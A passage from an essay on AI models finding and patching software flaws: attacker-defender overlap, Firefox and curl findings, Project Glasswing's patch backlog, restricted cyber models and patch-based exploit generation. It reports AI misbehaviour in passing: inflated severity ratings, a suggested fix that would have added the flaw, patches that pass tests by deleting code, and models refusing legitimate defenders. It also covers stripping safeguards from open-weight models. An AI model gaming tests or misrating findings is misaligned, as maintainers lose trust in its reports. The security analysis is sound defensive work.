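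But a third is not the chance that two particular searchers find the same flaw. If a hundred people scan Samba, two of them may well find the same bug even if any given pair rarely would. This distinction hardly matters to a defender, because popular software also has many attackers, and only one of them needs to find the flaw. The bigger gap in the evidence is that attackers don't report the flaws they find. When two strangers report the same flaw in the same week, it is reasonable to suspect that someone else has found it and kept quiet, but nobody can count such people.

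*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten AI models, all small or cheap, could find 95 real flaws that another AI system, from the company AISLE, had already discovered in eight open-source projects. Each model read the relevant files four times. The best model found 65 of the flaws, and the worst found about 40. There were 21 flaws that every model found and 11 that none did.

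Cheap AI models can find most of the flaws that a commercial AI system found, and an attacker can afford them. Three inexpensive models, reading the code twelve times in total, found 70 of those flaws for $66. But Simecek and colleagues made the task easier than a real search by telling the models which files to read. They also work for AISLE, which sells flaw-finding software. The flaws were also public, so some of the models' training data may have included them.

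The kind of code made a large difference. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, which are used for websites. Nine of the 11 that no model found were in C, an older language used for much of the internet's basic software. In C programs, the evidence for a flaw often lies outside the file that contains it. Models therefore tend to find the same easy flaws, but attackers and defenders can still find different ones in the code where a flaw may do the most damage.

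Chance also affects which flaws an AI model finds, so repeated scans with the same model can give different results. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found fairly stable results on small JavaScript examples. Of the 158 known flaws that its models found at least once, they found 134 in all five identical scans. In the real projects that Simecek and colleagues used, most successes came in only some of the four readings. PentesterLab (2026) describes a similar result from the security company Aikido, which ran ten models three times each on 32 recent flaws. For most of the models, the three runs combined found many more flaws than a single run. A defender who scans a program only once may therefore miss flaws that an attacker later finds with the same model.

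*PROBE* tests whether AI models find the same bugs as people. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months, and gave ten AI models the code as it stood before those fixes. The best run found only 21% of the bugs, but a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of a sample of the models' other reports as real bugs. The models and the maintainers were mostly finding different bugs. Repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes.

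These were ordinary bugs, and most were probably no use to an attacker. If the pattern also holds for security flaws, Rescorla may still be right about a defender who relies on human searchers, since they would mostly find flaws that an attacker with an AI model would not. A defender with a similar AI model would find more of the attacker's flaws, and this overlap seems large enough to make searching worthwhile, at least for the easier flaws.

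Overlap also hurts the defender, who has only days to fix a flaw if somebody else is likely to find it within days. In May 2026 serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Under Rescorla's assumption a slow fix did little harm, because attackers probably didn't know of the flaw, but it is much more dangerous when attackers and defenders use the same AI models.

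### Whether Firefox is running out of flaws

According to the formula, defenders have the advantage once they have found most of the flaws. Firefox is the best place to look for evidence of this, because Mozilla publishes its flaw counts and several AI models have searched the browser within a year.

The work began in early 2026, when Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for bugs and sent Mozilla more than 100 reports. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that these led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, released on 24 February. Mozilla then built its own search system and tried several models in it. In April it announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview.

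Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger a high-severity flaw. One of the bugs Mozilla later described was 15 years old and another was 20, although outsiders had been examining the code throughout and Mozilla had been *fuzzing* it (running the program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks). Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the number extraordinary. "Zero-days" is a loose description, because Mozilla keeps its highest rating, critical, for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using, and it gave none of the 271 that rating.

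Mozilla's total for April was even larger, at 423 security bugs fixed, compared with the usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423, and Mozilla's staff found another 111 in other ways, partly with Mythos Preview and partly with other AI models and fuzzing.

On 30 September, Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) reported that Mozilla had listed 76 vulnerabilities in Firefox. At the end of October, TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) counted 167 security fixes in Firefox 159. In November, OpenAI announced that its new security model, GPT-6 Cyber, had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026).

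| Date | Count | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 to 30 a month | Security bugs fixed |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month | Security bugs fixed |
| April 2026 | 423 | Security bugs fixed, 271 of them found by Mythos Preview for Firefox 150 |
| Late September 2026 | 76 | Vulnerabilities on Mozilla's list |
| Late October 2026 | 167 | Security fixes in Firefox 159 |
| November 2026 | 81 | New high-severity flaws found with GPT-6 Cyber |

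The most encouraging comparison is between the two big AI searches. Mythos Preview found 180 high-severity flaws in April, and GPT-6 Cyber, a newer and probably stronger model, found fewer than half as many. The difference could mean that fewer flaws were left, or it could be due entirely to how the second search was done, since another company ran it with its own methods and an unknown budget. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than previously thought.

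The number of fixes in each release is even harder to interpret, because Mozilla has changed how it lists them. Until the autumn it grouped the memory bugs its own staff had found, so Firefox 150 listed 316 bugs under only three CVE numbers. Now every bug gets its own entry (Mozilla, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158*, 2026). The CVE count would therefore have risen steeply since April even if the number of bugs had fallen. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because companies don't have to assign a CVE number to a flaw they find themselves.

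Mozilla has also released new versions more often since September. Firefox 158 came out on 13 October, and TecStudio reported on its successor 16 days later. If engineers made all 167 fixes in that time, they fixed about ten security bugs a day, compared with 14 a day in April. That is a much smaller fall than in the raw totals, and there is no steady decline, because the October figure is more than double September's.

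The workload supports the same conclusion. In November 2026 the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. Google's Chrome browser fixed a record 429 flaws in June. Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, is fairly optimistic that AI is moving fast enough for engineers to fix the flaws before anyone abuses them. He may be right even if the flaws don't run out.

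A cleaner test would be to run the same AI model on Firefox every month with the same budget and see whether it finds fewer flaws. Even then, a low count could mean either that few flaws remain or that the model has reached its limit. According to HackerOne, Anthropic ran two models on roughly the same thousand open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused about 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos also took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus took full control of none. A maintainer who had fixed everything Opus could find might have wrongly thought that few flaws remained.

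Searching harder with one model brings diminishing returns. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, at several levels of effort. The highest level cost 16 times as much as the lowest ($131 against $8) but produced only about three times as many reports. Diminishing returns slow down attackers too, and Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this effect doesn't change the basic pattern of their formula. But it does make the last flaws more expensive to find, and those matter most to an attacker who needs only one.

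The backlog is large too, at least for ordinary bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs AI models report would still be unfixed in ten years. Mozilla fixes bugs much faster, but in May it said it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

One small part of Firefox's stock of flaws does seem to be exhausted. Outside researchers had several times used the same kind of trick to break out of one of the browser's protective layers, and Mozilla's engineers eventually redesigned that part of the browser so that the trick no longer worked. According to the search logs, the AI models tried it repeatedly in 2026 and failed each time. Apart from that, it isn't yet possible to tell from Firefox's counts whether it has passed the peak.

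### Giving defenders the strongest models first

If attackers and defenders get better tools at the same time, they pass through the stage at which attackers gain the most. AI companies can try to avoid that stage by giving the best tools to defenders first. The formula shows how much this head start could help.

If there are ten flaws and each side has an effort of 2, the attacker can expect to have 1.6 zero-days. If only the defender then gets a better model, which raises the defender's effort to 8, that number drops to 2 × 2/10 = 0.4. If the attacker gets the model first instead, it rises to 8 × 8/10 = 6.4, sixteen times as many as when the defender gets it first.

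But the advantage is temporary. Once the attacker also reaches 8, the figure returns to 1.6, where it began. The two sides have avoided the peak of 2.5, but the defender gains a lasting benefit only by using the head start to find and fix almost every flaw.

Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave the model Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. By late May the partners and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic said it held the model back because no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. It also expected many other companies to have equally capable models soon.

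OpenAI built a two-tier system of vetted access called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, as the starting point for most defenders. It covers work such as finding flaws, reviewing code and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security research, including building exploits to check how dangerous a flaw is. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced the first of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August 2026, days after delaying its next general model, Astra, because of the hacking ability Astra showed in safety tests. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November, at first only for selected Red customers.

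The head start lasts until attackers have equally capable tools. They don't need to pass OpenAI's vetting, because they can use an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The Hacker News notes that people are increasingly removing the safeguards from such models and abusing them.

In April 2026, the open-weight models were clearly behind. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested three leading commercial models and two open ones on two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and none found either flaw without very revealing hints. In May, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none.

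The gap then seems to have narrowed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reported that the security company Forescout tested 50 models and named a newer Kimi, K2.5, and Opus 4.6 as the most capable. In July the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash came second among the ten cheap models that Simecek and colleagues tested, with 62 flaws out of 95. In August Aikido announced that DeepSeek and another Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, were "now frontier". Antipov (2026) reported in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that by the end of October Mozilla had seen signs that GLM 5.3 could work out from a patch how to attack older versions of Firefox.

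Together, these results suggest a head start of perhaps six months for some tasks, but this is a rough guess because the tests measured different things. Finding a known flaw again in the right file is much easier than finding an unknown one somewhere in a browser, and so is working backwards from a patch. An open-weight model could do well on all these tests and still be far behind Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws. The companies' own models have also improved. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on a test of turning known flaws into exploits, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber three months earlier. Each restricted model gives its users a new head start, so defenders may keep a lead for as long as the best models stay ahead of the open ones.

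Those outside the programmes don't share that lead. Anthropic itself wrote of an "urgent need" for as many organisations as possible to improve their defences, but 50 partners is a small number. Axios reported in August that the leading AI models were refusing requests even from many defenders with some access. OpenAI's own tests show a large difference between access tiers. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of a set of tasks that required building exploits for widely used programs. GPT-6 Astra, with the access that Daybreak Blue customers get, refused every task, according to InternetUA.

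Those refusals are reasonable, because a person who asks for an exploit may intend to use it. But a criminal can avoid them by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, while an honest researcher without Red access may have to settle for a weaker tool. Restricted release works best if the restricted models are far better than the open ones. If they are only slightly better, restricting them mostly hinders unvetted defenders.

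They still have useful options. Mozilla found a number of serious bugs with publicly available models before it had Mythos Preview, and it advises other projects to start now with whatever models they can get. Money is probably not the main obstacle either, given what Simecek and colleagues found for $66.

People are harder to find. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and in February the company had to pull in several engineering teams to deal with the first hundred or so reports. Many open-source projects have only a few volunteers and no security specialists. If such a project gets a powerful AI model and no extra help, it may find more flaws than it can fix, like the defender who found eight and fixed four. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme that OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started for these projects in June 2026. The programme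 offers maintainers AI-assisted searches and security engineers who review the findings and help write the patches.

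## Checking what AI finds and writing the fix

Early on 5 November 2026, the maintainers of curl received an automated email from Anthropic that listed 45 vulnerabilities in their code. curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and manufacturers build it into phones, cars, televisions and medical devices. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations. The maintainers had asked for the scan, and they now had to read 45 reports and decide what to do about each one.

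### From report to patch

Maintainers who receive a report first have to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could use it and how much harm that would do, and check that nobody has reported it already. Then somebody has to write a fix, test it and get the project to accept it.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's security team handled security reports when it was receiving three or four a week. One of the team's seven experienced maintainers usually replied within an hour. Several of them then spent from a few hours to several days on the claim, and they dismissed most reports. If the vulnerability was real, they agreed on its severity with the person who reported it and worked out a first patch, partly to make sure they understood the problem.

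A good report includes a small test that triggers the flaw. Writing one used to take the finder a lot of work, but AI models can now often do it on request. Models have also largely stopped inventing flaws. Stenberg wrote in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* in October 2026 that false AI reports had practically disappeared since the spring. But curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI, and Stenberg finds a large number of good reports much harder to handle. Good reports take more work because the maintainer has to fix the flaw instead of discarding the report.

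AI models are still poor at judging whether a bug matters. Anthropic's model had rated one of the 45 reported curl flaws as medium severity and the other 44 as low. The maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). They judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have replaced correct code with code that introduced the vulnerability the report described.

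Curl accepted only five of the 45 reports (11%) as vulnerabilities, but another 36 also identified something to fix. Stenberg considers them good reports that far too readily label a bug a vulnerability. Many recent AI reports to curl describe problems that require strange combinations of its options, which real programs are unlikely to use. The project had also recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have passed a year earlier.

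curl isn't typical either, because people have tested and audited it more than almost any other program written in C. When Mythos Preview scanned it in May, only one real vulnerability remained after the maintainers had checked the results, and it was of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing", as Security Affairs reported in *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*.

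The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic, had a better experience. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. Arapov particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately. Pogorelec also describes a test in which professional security testers checked 97 findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner, all rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. These results are compatible with curl's, because nearly all the curl reports were of low severity, where it is hardest to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

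### What happened to Project Glasswing's findings

Anthropic's models have been searching open-source software on a large scale as part of Project Glasswing, the programme that gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. A finding starts as a *candidate*, a suspected flaw that nobody has checked. Anthropic passes candidates to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, assess how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends raw findings directly to maintainers who prefer them.

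The table combines May figures from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* and Anthropic's May update with figures Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard in November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
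| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, Anthropic's total grew by about 21 reports a day, while patches grew by about three a day. Not every report needs a patch, since most went out without outside review and may include false alarms, but flaws are still being found much faster than they are fixed.

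In its May update, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. The first was that maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a finder publishes the details. That no longer explains the missing patches for flaws reported by May. In early September the dashboard showed 421 patches, and even if all of them had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, nearly three-quarters of those reports would still have had no known patch after more than 90 days. The second reason was that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to use Claude to look for the patches and probably misses some. The third, Anthropic acknowledged, was that it was adding work for people who already had too much to do.

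Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches. Reporting a flaw sets a deadline after which the finder may publish it. If a project can properly fix ten flaws in 90 days but receives forty, it has to rush the work, ask for more time or let the finder publish flaws that still have no patch. Reporting ten at a time, starting with the most serious, could protect users better.

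Waiting is risky because others, including attackers, may find the same flaw. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Anthropic also has backlogs in reviewing and reporting flaws. By November, the outside firms had yet to review more than 31,000 candidates. They had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 through this route. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known to maintainers, but Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many that were real. More reviewers would therefore help only if people also had time to write up, receive and fix the flaws they confirmed.

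Anthropic's answer was OSS Scanner, the service that sent the email to curl. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck. Projects that sign up receive reports no human has checked, which speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to maintainers. These reports carry no 90-day deadline, so maintainers are under less time pressure. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This condition is sensible, but it excludes the overloaded projects that most need help.

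### Two counts of the same fixes

The harshest published assessment of Glasswing is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. In November, it counted only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and called this "a staggering failure". Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 fixes on the same date. The success rate varies more than twentyfold depending on which numbers are used to calculate it.

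| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 217 ÷ 37,966 | 0.6% | Fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger, as a share of all candidates |
| 629 ÷ 37,966 | 1.7% | Patches on the dashboard, as a share of all candidates |
| 629 ÷ 5,087 | 12% | Patches on the dashboard, as a share of flaws reported to maintainers |

VulnCheck's 0.6% figure is a misleading measure of how well flaws get fixed, because its denominator is all candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Maintainers had never heard of most of these, so they could hardly have fixed them. Dividing by the flaws reported to maintainers is fairer to them, although it leaves out the thousands of confirmed flaws that Anthropic had not reported. The 0.6% figure mainly shows how much faster Claude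 has produced candidates than people have checked, reported and fixed them.

The two counts of fixes are harder to reconcile. The 217 figure comes from Anthropic's *ledger*, a public list that had 7,349 entries on 2 November. At first an entry shows little more than a date and a cryptographic fingerprint of the report. Anthropic reveals the project and the kind of bug only when the disclosure period ends, normally about 45 days after a patch comes out. A recently patched flaw might therefore appear as fixed on the dashboard but not yet in the ledger.

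That delay can't explain the whole gap. In September, Garrity noticed that the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger only 202. The 45 days should have passed for all 421 by November, yet the ledger had gained just 15 fixes, for a total of 217. VulnCheck suspects that a bug in the ledger makes too many entries appear as "disclosed". VulnCheck's own list also contains 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. Since a public CVE usually appears along with the fix, 217 is probably much too low. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic about VulnCheck's analysis and had received no reply by publication.

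VulnCheck also points out that the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. In the ledger, a "duplicate" is a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck is wrong to treat the rise as evidence that other people found the flaws while Anthropic held them back. The rise is still embarrassing because Anthropic admits that it had already reported many of these duplicates, so some maintainers presumably had to work out that two reports described one bug.

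Anthropic's most flattering number, that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, also needs care because it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because nobody can reach the faulty code. It measures how often Claude is right that a bug exists, while curl's 11% comes closer to measuring how often a bug is worth a maintainer's time. Claude also exaggerates severity. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A maintainer who can't trust Claude's ratings has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

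The security expert Bruce Schneier had voiced similar doubts in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the search for flaws but found it weird that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. In the update he was criticising, Anthropic had explained that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. The ledger partly answers his objection. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered it since the fingerprint was made, though this doesn't show that the flaw was real or serious.

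Schneier was right that outsiders couldn't check the claims in June, and most of the claims are still hard to check. But the maintainers' reports of being overloaded and the unusually large share of Glasswing reports sent without review are now enough to explain why there were so few patches, without supposing that Anthropic made up the flaws.

### Fixes that companies make in private

The ledger covers only open-source software, but Glasswing's partners also searched their own products. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its staff thought the false-alarm rate was lower than that of human testers. Neither the ledger nor VulnCheck's fraction includes fixes that partners made privately in their own code.

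Firefox's maintainers fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in a single release, more than VulnCheck counted for the entire open-source effort. Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model less capable than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It says this was fast largely because the companies were fixing their own code, whereas volunteers usually have to fix open-source projects through coordinated disclosure.

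Outsiders can't verify the figure of 2,100, and many of those flaws may have been trivial. Still, the explanation is plausible. A company can order its engineers to drop other work, and those engineers know the code and can test the fix on their own systems. Curl's maintainers have to allow for uses of the program they have never seen. So the low figures for open-source software don't show that AI-assisted patching is slow everywhere, although a great deal of commercial software contains open-source components, and fixes for those have to wait for the same volunteers.

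### How well AI writes patches

Many of the reports Anthropic sent to curl included a suggested patch. Stenberg says a few were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Fixing the bugs took longer than finding them, but thirteen days after the email arrived, a small team had fixed 30 of the 41 real problems while other reports kept arriving.

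AI systems have done better in competitions. The largest was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, held in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that searched for flaws and patched them without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs. According to DARPA's results, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. On average, they took about 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them.

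Those totals pool the work of seven systems, so they overstate what a defender with only one of them could expect. The organisers had also planted the flaws themselves, so unlike any maintainer, they knew where each one was, had inputs that triggered it and could test patches automatically. The contest showed that AI can take under an hour to write a patch that passes such tests. Serious flaws from Glasswing took two weeks on average to patch, and an AI model would need very little of that time to write the code.

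Google DeepMind tried its system CodeMender on a harder task, getting patches into real projects. CodeMender runs a program to find the cause of a flaw, proposes a change, and checks that the change fixes the cause, keeps other functions working and follows the project's style. A separate AI agent looks for differences in behaviour between the old code and the new, and CodeMender revises the patch if the agent finds a problem. When Google announced the system in October 2025, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, some of them to programs with millions of lines of code. This is good evidence that AI can write acceptable patches, but the average was only twelve a month, and Google researchers reviewed every patch before sending it.

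A few benchmarks test AI models on both attacking and repairing the same software, which allows a more direct comparison. BountyBench, released in 2025 by a Stanford-led team, uses 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In the exploit task, an agent gets a description of the flaw and has to build a working attack. In the patch task, it has to change the code so that a known attack fails and the program still passes its tests. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 32.5%. Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. The researchers' own agents were more evenly balanced, patching 45% to 60% and exploiting 40% to 67.5%.

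These results suggest that AI is at least as useful for repair as for attack, but the models tested are now well out of date, and the balance may depend on the kind of software. EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in early 2026, tests agents on programs that control cryptocurrency. The agents did best at exploiting flaws, where they could keep trying until they had taken all the money. They were weaker at patching, partly because removing a subtle flaw without breaking anything else was difficult.

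Patch scores also depend on how hard the tests are, because a patch can pass all of them and still be wrong. In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT re-examined patches from GenProg, an early program for repairing bugs automatically. Its developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only two. Most of the patches that had seemed to work did the equivalent of deleting the code that contained the bug, which stops a crash but also removes whatever that code was supposed to do.

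Modern systems are much better, but the problem remains. PVBench, a benchmark of 209 flaws from 20 projects, first tests each patch in the usual way, by running the original attack and the program's existing tests, then runs additional tests based on how the developers' own fix behaves. More than 40% of the patches that passed the usual tests failed the additional ones. If that holds more widely, a maintainer who relied on the usual tests would often accept patches that behave differently from the developers' fix. Some of those differences would be harmless, but others would leave the software open to attack.

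### Why a fix is harder to check than an exploit

An engineer checks an exploit by running it. If it gives access that it shouldn't even once, the flaw is real, which is why Arapov likes reports that include an exploit. AI models can also improve quickly at building exploits because they get a clear result after each attempt.

A single run can't show that a fix works. An exploit shows that at least one input makes the program do something forbidden, but a correct fix has to prevent that for all inputs and keep every legitimate use working as before. A program like curl accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to rely on samples.

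Testing on random inputs is good at finding failures that users would hit by accident. If a patched program handles a million randomly chosen inputs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million such inputs. That may be excellent for ordinary users, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If one failing input exists, the attacker can look for it and then send it every time.

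A patch that misses such an input has usually fixed only the symptom. For example, a report might show that a very long file name crashes a program, and a careless patch might reject long file names. If the mistake is in shared code that also handles web addresses, the original attack fails and all the tests pass, but a long web address still triggers the bug. To notice this, a reviewer has to understand why the program crashed and where else the same thing could happen.

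AI can help with that search. Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who feed each newly announced fix in curl to their models and look for omissions or similar mistakes nearby. A maintainer could run the same check before releasing the fix. But if a second model finds nothing wrong, that gives only limited reassurance, particularly if it is similar to the model that wrote the patch and misses the same errors.

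Checking that the patch breaks nothing else is also necessary, and can be even harder, because nobody has a full list of what the program is supposed to do. Some users depend on undocumented behaviour. An attacker whose exploit crashes can adjust it and try again, while a maintainer who releases a bad patch may break software on millions of machines and make their owners less willing to install the next patch.

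A mathematical proof could show that a program behaves correctly on every input, and AI models have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. But someone has to state exactly what the program should do, and that statement rarely exists for old software.

### Reducing the maintainers' work

Finders could attach a tested patch to every report. This would help with simple bugs, and even a poor patch can show a maintainer where the problem is. But a suggested fix can also mislead, and a maintainer in a hurry might have followed the advice in the backwards report to curl. Stenberg also complains that AI reports run to hundreds of lines however simple the bug, and curl now asks people to explain an issue briefly in their own words. Maintainers would save more time with a short explanation, a test that triggers the flaw, a small patch and a new test to show that the flaw stays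 fixed than with a long report with code attached.

The security company AISLE shows how well this can work when people are involved. Its engineers used AI tools on curl for about a year and found 35 vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers, more than anyone else had found in the project. They and their colleagues also wrote several dozen of the changes that curl accepted. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), curl's maintainer Stenberg has only praise for the cooperation and credits the company's "team of skilled humans" as well as its findings. Stenberg's complaint is evidently not about AI as such, since AISLE used it too. But AISLE's staff did much of the work that curl's maintainers would otherwise have had to do.

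That approach costs more than sending an email, so it needs funding. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. TNW (2026) reported that the grants would support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways others can copy, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. According to SecurityWeek, the money comes as Claude credits and goes to organisations that help maintainers. The credits can pay for a model to draft and test patches, but they can't directly pay volunteers for the time to review them, which is scarcer.

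Paying maintainers deals with the shortage more directly. Stenberg worked on curl as a hobby for 23 years before a company, wolfSSL, began paying him to work on it full-time. Funding takes time to help, however, because new reviewers must learn the code and earn the project's trust. Rewards for finding flaws encourage more reports, which most overloaded projects don't need, and curl no longer offers them. Rewards for accepted fixes would be better, although they could tempt people to submit many trivial patches that maintainers would have to review.

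Curl has tried to spread the work instead. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess them, improve the fix or look for related mistakes before the release. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described the change as a matter of survival because the key maintainers were close to their limit. He concedes that each report will take just as much work as before and that attackers will have slightly longer to use these flaws. Serious flaws are still reported privately.

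Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests fixes, requires a person to approve each one. Accepting patches automatically once they pass enough tests would be the fastest option, but patches often pass the usual tests and are still wrong, so requiring approval seems justified for now. However, a person who approves hundreds of patches a week may not be checking them carefully.

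Automatic acceptance makes more sense where a mistake does little harm and can be undone quickly. A company that runs a website could let AI patch it, try the new version on 1% of visitors and go back to the old one within minutes if something breaks. An incomplete fix would leave the site no worse off than before, as long as the patch added no new flaw. Curl's maintainers can't do this, because they have no way to recall a release once it is inside a car or a medical device, and the owner may go years without installing another.

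## Publishing a fix that attackers can also read

Anyone who can read a patch can usually work out what was wrong with the program. If a new version rejects file names longer than 255 characters, longer names probably caused trouble in the old one, and an attacker can test that guess on a private copy. Open-source projects publish every line they change. Most companies that sell software keep their source code secret, but their customers receive the finished program, so an attacker can still compare the new version with the old.

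A patch saves attackers the work of finding the flaw. Attackers who already knew about it gain nothing, but others can start building an exploit the day the patch comes out, and that exploit may work on every machine that has not been patched.

### From patch to exploit

David Brumley and three colleagues showed in 2008 that a computer could do much of this work by itself. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, they describe a program that compared Microsoft software before and after a patch and looked for an input that would trigger the flaw. It found one for each of the five patches they tried, usually within minutes. Some of these inputs only crashed the software, and the method suited only patches that added a missing check. But patches took about a day to reach most computers through Windows Update, so an attacker with such a tool who received a patch early could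 have attacked machines still waiting for it.

People were much slower when they wanted an exploit that worked reliably. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits from a private group of skilled researchers. The median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days. Nearly a third took a week or less, and about a tenth took more than 90 days. Nobody had patched these flaws, so the researchers had no fix to learn from.

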